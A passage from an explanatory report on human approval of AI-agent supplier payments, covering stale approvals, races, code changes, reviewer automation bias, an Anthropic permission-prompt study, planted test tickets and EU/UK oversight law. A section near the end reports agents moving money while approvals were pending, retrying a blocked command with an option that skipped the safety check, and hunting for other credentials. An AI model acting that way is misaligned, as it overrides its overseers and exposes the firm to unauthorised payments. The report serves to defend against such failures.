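The safeguards cut the system's speed to about a seventh of the simplest version's, which hardly matters for 300 bills a day. Xu's study is a single-author preprint without peer review. Its tests ran against a small local database that returned an answer to every query about past actions, whereas a bank may answer late or only by phone.

An approval stays used while the payment's outcome is unknown. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, does not automatically make an approval usable again after a lost reply, and it requires the software to account for effects that may still arrive late before anyone issues a new approval. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) treats an approval as used if a crash may have come after the order was sent, unless there is proof that nothing happened or the target accepts an idempotency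 key. Resending the same order with the same key does not need a new approval, because it is the same payment.

### Why a reversal may fail

A workflow may also have to undo steps it has already finished. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into smaller transactions, each with a *compensating transaction* that undoes its effect. If the third step fails, the software undoes the second and then the first, for example by canceling a delivery slot and then releasing the money it had set aside for a bill.

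A compensating transaction for a wire is a request to send the money back. The recipient can refuse, as some of Revlon's lenders did. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that compensation can fail, cost money or leave part of the effect in place. If a supplier returns a duplicate $48,200 wire after a month, the firm has still gone a month without the money and may have paid two bank fees.

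Compensating too early can also cause a duplicate payment. Suppose the software treats the unconfirmed wire as failed and marks the invoice unpaid again. The agent proposes paying the invoice in the next payment run, and meanwhile the original wire arrives. The software should find out what happened to a payment before trying to undo it. It should also send the wire only after completing every step that might fail but can be reliably reversed, such as reserving money from the budget. Later steps, such as the ledger entry, should be safe to repeat until they succeed.

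### What to check again after the wait

A genuine approval can be out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a firm that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, so the old approval no longer allows the payment. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long interrupt. A supplier payment requires more checks than these.

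| What to read again | Possible change | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's details | The account in the register changes again, or the firm blocks the supplier | Void |
| Invoice | The supplier withdraws or corrects it, or someone pays it | Void |
| Sanctions lists | A government adds the supplier or its owner | Void, and the software rejects the payment |
| Reviewer's authority | The controller's account turns out to be stolen | Void |
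| Policy | The firm withdraws the version used for the ticket | Void |
| Exchange rate | A euro bill costs more than the approved maximum | Void |
| Bank balance | The account holds only $30,000 | Still valid until it expires; the payment waits |
| Supplier's postal address | Someone corrects a typing error | Still valid |

An approval for a foreign-currency bill should state the maximum cost in the payer's own currency. Suppose the controller approves a €40,000 payment at up to $47,000. At $1.16 per euro, the bill costs $46,400 and the payment can proceed. If the rate rises to $1.18, the bill costs $47,200 and the approval is void.

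Budgets need particular care because other payments can use them up while a payment awaits approval. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call the result a *stale approval*. For example, a department has $60,000 left when the controller opens the ticket, but the agent makes $15,000 of smaller payments before the approval, leaving $45,000 for a $48,200 payment. The software can prevent this by reserving the $48,200 when it holds the payment, or it can check the budget again before paying and refuse if too little is left. Reserving the money is better for bills the firm already owes, because the reviewer's work won't be wasted.

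As with running totals, the software must check the budget and spend from it in one step. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the software checked the budget and made the transfer in separate steps, an average of about 79 went through. The methods that kept the budget from changing between the check and the transfer allowed exactly 50.

#### Harmless changes

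A simpler rule would void the approval whenever anything in the supplier's record changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of rule with one that checks only specified conditions, using a database and 16 computer administration tasks, such as deleting a file or granting access. Comparing the record's version number blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, while checking the conditions blocked none. Both rules stopped every unsafe action covered by the specified conditions.

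The researchers then tested five dangers that those conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three but missed the other two because the relevant change was in a different table.

The best rule for payments probably combines the two. The software should check the specific conditions in the table above, and also void the approval if the version number of the supplier's bank details has changed for any reason. These details rarely change, so this will cause few false alarms. The software should record the version number itself, because Zheng and colleagues found that unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of cases when the model supplied it.

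A gap will remain between the last check and the payment. The firm can briefly lock its own supplier record, but it can't lock a government's sanctions list. In the same study, checking against a separate authorisation service gave an unsafe-action rate of 9.1% when the researchers deliberately made changes during the gap. When changes came at random times, the rate was at most 0.5%. Checking outside sources immediately before sending the payment keeps the gap short.

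### Three races

A *race* is a situation in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first.

#### Two reviewers click at once

The controller claims the ticket and spends 35 minutes on the phone. The claim lapses after 30 minutes, and a colleague takes the ticket. At 10:20 the controller clicks "Approve" just as the colleague clicks "Refuse". If the software checks the ticket's status and then changes it in a separate step, both clicks can pass the check, and the payment could go out while the ticket is marked "rejected".

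The conditional update described earlier prevents this. Here it is in the database language SQL, without the maker-checker condition.

```
UPDATE tickets
SET    status = 'approved',
       decided_by = :reviewer,
       decided_at = now()
WHERE  ticket_id = 'T-8841'
  AND  status = 'claimed'
  AND  claimed_by = :reviewer
  AND  revision = 1
  AND  deadline > now();
```

The controller's update changes no rows because the claim now belongs to the colleague, so the refusal stands. A double-click by one reviewer is also harmless, because the ticket is already approved when the second click is processed.

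The payment service needs a similar update to change the ticket from "approved" to "used", so that two copies of the service cannot both use the approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) explains that comparing version numbers before a separate write is not enough, because another change can arrive between the comparison and the write.

#### The approval arrives after expiry

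The ticket expires at 16:05 on 17 October, but the job that marks old tickets as expired runs only every five minutes. When the controller clicks "Approve" at 16:07, the ticket's status is still "claimed". The approval fails anyway because the last line of the update compares the deadline with the database's clock. A wrong clock on the reviewer's computer doesn't affect this check.

The workflow may also have its own timer, which can end a moment before or after the ticket's deadline. In Temporal's sample, the workflow stops waiting after five minutes by default. If the timer ends just as an approval arrives, the ticket could be marked "approved" while the workflow closes without paying. To avoid this, the workflow should try to change the ticket to "expired" with its own conditional update. If that update changes no rows, the workflow reads the ticket again and, if it is approved, continues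 to the re-check.

#### Someone pays the invoice by another route

At 10:19 a colleague pays invoice 20417 through the bank's website, intending to enter it in the ledger later. At 10:20 the controller approves the ticket. The re-check finds the invoice still unpaid in the ledger, so the firm pays again. The conditional update doesn't prevent this, because the colleague never touched the ticket. An idempotency key doesn't either, because the bank received two separate orders without a common key.

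The firm needs one record for each debt, and every payment toward that debt must claim the record, however the payment is sent. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking the actions agents propose, refuses or escalates a second charge for the same obligation even if the agent supplies a new key. A database can block a second charge by allowing only one active payment per supplier and invoice number. The software must treat "20417" and "INV-20417" as the same number. If the firm pays some bills in instalments, it should track the amount still owed instead.

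This works only if staff cannot pay outside the system. The firm could remove their permission to create payments on the bank's website, keeping one emergency account for the finance director. Searching the bank's recent payments just before sending would catch some duplicates, but it could miss a payment the colleague made seconds earlier.

### Changes to code and policy during the wait

Programmers may update the workflow while a payment waits. Suppose they add a sanctions check before the step that creates the ticket. The $48,200 payment already has a ticket, so its recorded history doesn't include the check. When Temporal replays that history with the new code, the steps don't match and the payment gets stuck.

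Temporal's patching feature lets old and new runs take different paths through the same code.

```
if patched("sanctions-check"):
    activity check_sanctions(proposal)

activity create_ticket(ticket_id, proposal)
```

A new workflow stores a marker in its history and runs the check. When the held payment's workflow replays, its history has no marker at this point, so it skips the check and matches its recorded steps.

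This keeps the workflow running, but the firm might pay a supplier that it has never checked against the new list. The check should therefore also run after the approval. In the earlier pseudocode, the safest place for it is inside `recheck_and_pay`. Programmers can change an Activity's code without causing a mismatch, and every held payment that hasn't reached the Activity will use the new version.

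Temporal can also keep each workflow on the version of the code that started it, with old and new Workers running side by side. This is easier to reason about than a file full of patches. But the firm must keep the old Workers running until their last payment finishes, and any bug in the old code remains until then. With a three-day limit on tickets, the wait should usually be only a few days.

Policy changes require a different decision, because an old rule may still be acceptable. If the firm raises the agent's limit from $10,000 to $15,000, existing approvals can stand. If a fraud exposes a gap in the old rules, the firm should mark that policy version as withdrawn so that the payment service refuses every unused approval given under it.

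### After a rejection

If the controller refuses the payment, the workflow resumes as it would after an approval, but it releases the reserved money and closes without paying. It must also report the refusal to the agent, which may otherwise treat the missing payment as an unfinished task and propose it again.

The wording makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that the software had blocked an action which was no longer safe. When the message said only that the version had changed and the models saw possibly outdated data, they tried again in 48.2% of cases. Showing them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. When the message also said that a condition had failed, the rate was 5.2%, and when it named the condition and its current value, it was 1.6%. Larger models may behave differently, but a specific message costs almost nothing. For this payment it could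 read:

> Invoice 20417 is unpaid and on hold because the supplier has not confirmed account 5520 0187 3946. Do not propose this payment again until the supplier register shows a confirmed account.

The message should not reveal how to avoid a review. "Refused because the amount is over $10,000" could prompt the agent to split the bill into five. If the controller suspects fraud, the agent should receive only a short instruction to stop, because it might repeat any details it was given in an email to the fraudster. The full reason should go on the ticket, where staff can read it.

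A refusal also differs from a timeout. The DBOS sample treats every answer except "approve" as a rejection, including no answer at all. This prevents refunds without approval, but it can also record a manager's rejection of a request that nobody may have read. If the agent instead receives "expired, no decision", it can accurately report that the request still needs attention.

If the agent revises its proposal, the software should open a new ticket. LangChain gives similar advice for approvals in an outside system. A changed request needs a new job, and the answer that resumes the workflow must not rewrite the original. If the agent lowers the amount to $42,800 after a refusal, putting the new amount on the old ticket would erase what the controller refused. A new ticket preserves the refusal and gives the revised payment its own idempotency key.

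The new ticket must wait if an earlier payment for the same invoice has an unknown outcome. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve $42,800 while the bank is still processing the original $48,200. The record of the debt prevents this because it keeps the invoice reserved for the unfinished payment. The firm should also limit repeated proposals, for instance by sending an invoice to its purchasing staff after two refusals, because each new attempt is another chance for a tired reviewer to approve a payment that should be refused.

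## Whether reviewers catch bad transactions

Suppose the controller approves the $48,200 payment and the money goes to a fraudster. The firm might tell its auditors that the payment was under human control because a person approved it. That claim rests on four premises, so it can be false even if the hold, the ticket and the re-check all work as designed.

1. The reviewer could tell a good payment from a bad one.
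2. The reviewer had the time and attention to do so.
3. The reviewer was free to refuse.
4. A refusal would have stopped the payment.

If all four conditions hold, the approval was a real decision, even if it was mistaken. Otherwise, the payment would probably have gone out no matter who reviewed it.

Under these premises, the catch rate is the product of four rates. Suppose a reviewer has the means to detect 90% of bad payments, notices 85% of those, and refuses 95% of the ones noticed, and 99% of refusals hold. The catch rate is then 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 72%, close to the 70% assumed in earlier calculations. On these invented figures, if reviewers refused every bad payment they noticed and every refusal held, the catch rate would rise only to 76.5%, because most of the loss comes from bad payments that reviewers can't detect or don't notice.

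### Telling a good payment from a bad one

A reviewer usually works from the documents the agent used, plus the agent's assessment of them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

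The table shows the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time, although the evidence was in the image in front of them. A controller looking at Harlow Packaging's new account number is worse off, because nothing on the screen can establish who owns the account.

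Specialists don't always defer to software, though. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied rather little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct. They were judging familiar kinds of images. A reviewer who can check the answer independently, such as by calling the supplier, needs the agent's opinion less.

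### Attention when bad payments are rare

Most proposed transactions are fine, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using tasks like looking for weapons in luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

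Many later experiments have reproduced the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift toward answering "nothing there" was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices.

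Signal detection theory separates these two things. Let *d′* be the reviewer's ability to tell bad payments from good ones, and *c* the reviewer's leaning towards approval. Then

catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

wrong refusals = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d′* at 2 and no leaning either way, a reviewer catches 84% of bad payments and refuses 16% of good ones. If *c* rises to 0.8, the same reviewer catches 58% and refuses under 4%. Managers may welcome the drop in wrong refusals without noticing what happened to the catch rate.

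Some leaning towards approval would be sensible if both mistakes cost the same, because most payments are good. They don't. To keep expected losses lowest, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a wrong refusal)/(cost of a missed bad payment)

times as likely to come from a bad payment as from a good one, where *p* is the share of bad payments. At 2% and equal costs, this threshold is 49. But with the earlier figures of $100 for a wrong refusal and $48,200 for a missed fraud, it is about 0.10, so the controller should approve only on evidence roughly ten times likelier to come from a genuine payment. The supplier's confirmation by phone meets this standard (98% against 5%). Matching documents (98% against 95%) do not.

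Reviewers' minds may also wander more when bad transactions are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses to it.

These numbers may not apply directly to payments. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller than the average they report, and few experiments went below 1%. Searching a cluttered image also differs from reading a ticket, where the account number is always in the same place. Matching unfamiliar faces is closer to document checking, and in one such task the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy. Even when a well-designed screen removes much of the searching, a reviewer can still expect the next ticket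 to be fine.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest relevant test of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code, traditionally asked the user before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default on several plans with "auto mode", in which a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and describes an experiment on how well people review them.

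The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran if they did.

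Testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
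| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, people would have been a weak backstop for the classifier. They would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit lowered the testers' rate, but even those who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands.

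Anthropic was judging its own product, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. It did not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work were wrongly blocked. The testers had little at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful than usual.

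The commands in that test were also clearly dangerous. The earlier post reports a harder test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A fraudulent supplier payment is more like these cases, because sending $48,200 is an ordinary action that is made wrong by a fact about the account.

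A controller is also better placed to check an agent's work than a programmer, who gave the agent its task, wants it finished and may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon. A controller who gets six tickets a day, had no part in preparing them and has a duty to check them should catch more than 13.6% of bad transactions, though how much more is a guess. If the controller caught only 13.6%, the break-even amount for changed accounts under the earlier cost rule would be $6,250 instead of $1,214, but the $48,200 payment would still be worth reviewing.

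Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of those who reject a plan presumably just want the work done another way, so the higher rate doesn't mean they catch more danger. But it does show that they can say no when a question comes at a natural pause and concerns something they care about. A ticket worded "Should $48,200 go to an account nobody has confirmed?" is closer to a plan than one worded as a request to allow a tool call.

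### Freedom to refuse

Reviewers who can refuse a payment may still have good reasons not to. Approving takes one click, while refusing means writing a note, delaying a supplier and perhaps explaining the decision to a manager. Most refusals will also turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of bad payments and refuses 2% of good ones. If two of 1,000 payments are bad, the reviewer will make about 1.4 correct refusals and 20 wrong ones on average. A manager who hears about every refusal would see that about 14 in 15 were wrong, even though the reviewer may be saving the firm a lot of money.

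There is less evidence on this premise than on the others. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect AI advice less on average but still accepted half of it. The paper suggests that people may accept advice because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Participants were free to refuse the advice, so doubt alone may not be enough to make reviewers reject a bad transaction. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An accounts employee can't turn off approval requests, but can approve them without reading them.

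The "keep on hold" button helps because it lets an unsure reviewer delay a payment without accusing anyone of fraud. Managers can help by leaving tickets per hour out of performance reviews and by treating a reasonable refusal of a legitimate payment as part of the job. They should also check how often senior staff overturn refusals, and whose, because a reviewer whose every refusal is overturned will soon stop refusing.

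### Whether a refusal would have held

An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may try to get around it. In Bank-World, some agents moved money while their requests were still pending. In one incident from Anthropic's earlier post, an agent's command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent began searching for other credentials after a login error. Both agents in that post were apparently trying to finish their tasks.

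This premise is the easiest for a firm to ensure, since it depends more on software and access rights than on anyone's alertness. If only the payment service can move money, and it pays nothing without a matching approval, it doesn't matter much whether the agent keeps trying. The remaining gap is that people can resubmit a refused bill or pay it through the bank's website. The firm can test all this by rejecting a harmless test payment and then trying to get it paid through every route that staff and agents have.

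### Why approval rates measure little

Managers often judge a queue by its approval rate because the software records it automatically. Suppose 10,000 tickets include 50 bad ones, and reviewers catch 35 of them and refuse nothing else. They approve 9,965 tickets, or 99.65%, which looks like rubber-stamping even though they caught 70% of the bad tickets.

| Reviewers | Bad payments stopped | Good payments refused | Approval rate |
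|---|---|---|---|
| Catch everything | 50 | 0 | 99.50% |
| Catch 35 | 35 | 0 | 99.65% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuse 300 tickets at random | 1 or 2 | 298 or 299 | 97% |

The approval rates of perfect and useless reviewers in the table differ by half a percentage point, and the reviewers with the lowest rate are guessing. Likewise, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't establish that users approve commands without looking at them, since nearly all the commands may have deserved approval. The experiment with the planted command is much better evidence of whether users look.

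A firm can't easily calculate from past tickets what share of bad transactions its reviewers catch. It knows which payments they refused, but a fraud they approved may surface only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. Some errors, such as an invoice padded by $300, never surface.

### Planted tickets

Putting known bad tickets into the queue solves this problem. The firm takes an old payment, changes one thing, such as the account number, and adds it to the reviewers' normal work. The payment service must identify the ticket as a test and block the payment, but nothing on the reviewer's screen should reveal that it is a test. If a reviewer calls a real supplier about an invented change of account, that counts as a catch, but the call may alarm the supplier. To avoid this, the firm can warn a few suppliers in advance or use an invented supplier whose phone number reaches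 a colleague.

Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted tickets. The true catch rate is unlikely to be exactly 70%, because another 100 tickets would give a slightly different count. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it:

[*x* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *x* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 60% to 78%.

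| Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

You can learn almost nothing from ten tickets. A hundred cost about $1,200 in reviewers' time, at the earlier figure of $12 each, and are enough to distinguish a queue that works from one like the testers', at 13.6%. They aren't enough to rank individual employees, each of whom may have seen only five. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the planted frauds are cruder than real ones, all three rows will overstate how well reviewers catch fraud.

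Planted tickets may improve reviewers' ability to catch bad transactions as well as measure it. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers scattered in 50 more displays with a known target and gave feedback after each, students found a larger share of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms, and searched for longer before answering "absent".

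In a second experiment with two kinds of target, most of the benefit was for the kind that appeared most often in the planted displays. A firm that plants only changed accounts might therefore train its reviewers to spot only changed accounts, and its measured catch rate would be higher than its real one. It should also plant duplicate invoices, inflated amounts and supplier names that are one letter off.

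Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one group to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms.

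Feedback seems able to help or hurt detection. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every search was associated with a stronger bias towards answering "nothing there", perhaps because it kept confirming that answer. Becker and colleagues conclude that their planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. For a payment queue, this suggests telling reviewers about the planted tickets they missed but not congratulating them on each routine approval, though nobody appears to have tested this with payments.

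#### Measures from the approval log

Hsu and colleagues recommend planted tests for financial agents, along with measures that a firm can draw from its records: how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the screen displayed the affected account and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The framework classifies an agent as handling whole tasks by itself if its reviewers approve reflexively.

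Each measure is easy to misread by itself. If a ticket stayed open for 15 minutes, the reviewer may have been checking it carefully or doing something else. Four seconds is too short for a phone call, so if a ticket approved that quickly is marked "supplier confirmed by phone", the firm should check the phone records. Edits are useful evidence because a reviewer usually has to read a proposal to correct it, though rewarding edits will lead reviewers to make pointless ones.

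The framework is a working draft. Hsu and colleagues don't know which log patterns reliably indicate a careful review, or whether tests of complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish people. These matter for practical reasons as well as fairness, because employees who fear planted tickets may refuse anything odd, which would raise the catch rate but leave good suppliers unpaid.

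### Legal standards for human oversight

European and UK law addresses some of the same premises, mainly to protect individuals. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

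In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not include agents that pay suppliers. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the date to 2 December 2027.

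European Commission researchers have cast doubt on how much human oversight achieves. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A biased recommendation about one applicant can be hard to recognise, so the result reflects people's ability to tell good advice from bad more than it reflects laziness.

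Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew heavily on it in deciding whether to make a contract, so having an employee at the end of the process did not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

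Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more such decisions than before, but for significant ones the organisation must let people obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, much of which predates the Act, says that reviewers need the authority and competence to override a recommendation and must weigh it with other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

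Neither privacy law would normally apply to the $48,200 payment, because Harlow Packaging is a company and these rights belong to individuals. They could apply if the firm used an agent to refuse refunds or credit to consumers. The UK test is still a sensible internal standard for supplier payments, but meeting it would not prove that reviewers catch bad transactions.

### Replacing approvals or sending people better cases

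One response to this evidence is to replace most human approvals with automated checks. Software applies the same checks to the fiftieth ticket as to the first, and a firm can test it on 1,000 cases before relying on it. In Anthropic's experiment, automated checks stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Asking someone to click through hundreds of prompts may also do harm, because it lets everyone believe that someone is checking them.

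The other response is to keep human reviewers but send them fewer cases, chosen because they deserve attention. Wei You Pan of MongoDB argues for this in The Business Times. He thinks a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgment, while assembling documents may not. His company sells software to banks, but Anthropic gives similar advice. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in its earlier post it said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such changes.

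Suppose an automated check selects 500 of the 10,000 tickets, including 45 of the 50 bad ones. Reviewing only these cuts the cost of reviews from $170,000 to $8,500. Nine per cent of the tickets reviewers see are now bad, up from 0.5%, which should make them more alert. The other five bad payments go out unreviewed, so reviewers need to catch 35 of the 45 they see, or 78%, to catch as many as before.

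The firm could instead block all 500 payments automatically. This would stop all 45 bad payments, but also 455 good ones, which would cost $45,500 to sort out at $100 each. If reviewers would catch 80% of the bad payments and wrongly refuse 2% of the good ones, using them would save about $36,000 but let nine more bad payments through. Review would then be cheaper only if the average loss from a missed payment were below about $4,000. If phone calls raised the catch rate to 95%, that threshold would rise to about $16,000. Critics of automatic blocking usually underrate it for large payments that would otherwise get only ordinary review.

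But an employee still has to work out which of the 500 blocked bills are genuine. As with any outright rejection, that employee can be deceived as easily as a reviewer.

When a payment over $10,000 goes to an account that hasn't changed in years, software can check it against the order, delivery note and past amounts at least as well as a tired accountant can. A firm could reasonably let software approve most of these payments. Payments to changed accounts should still go to a person, who can phone the supplier. Firms that disagree can test their reviewers and their automated check on the same planted tickets, and count the bad payments each one stops and the good ones it refuses.
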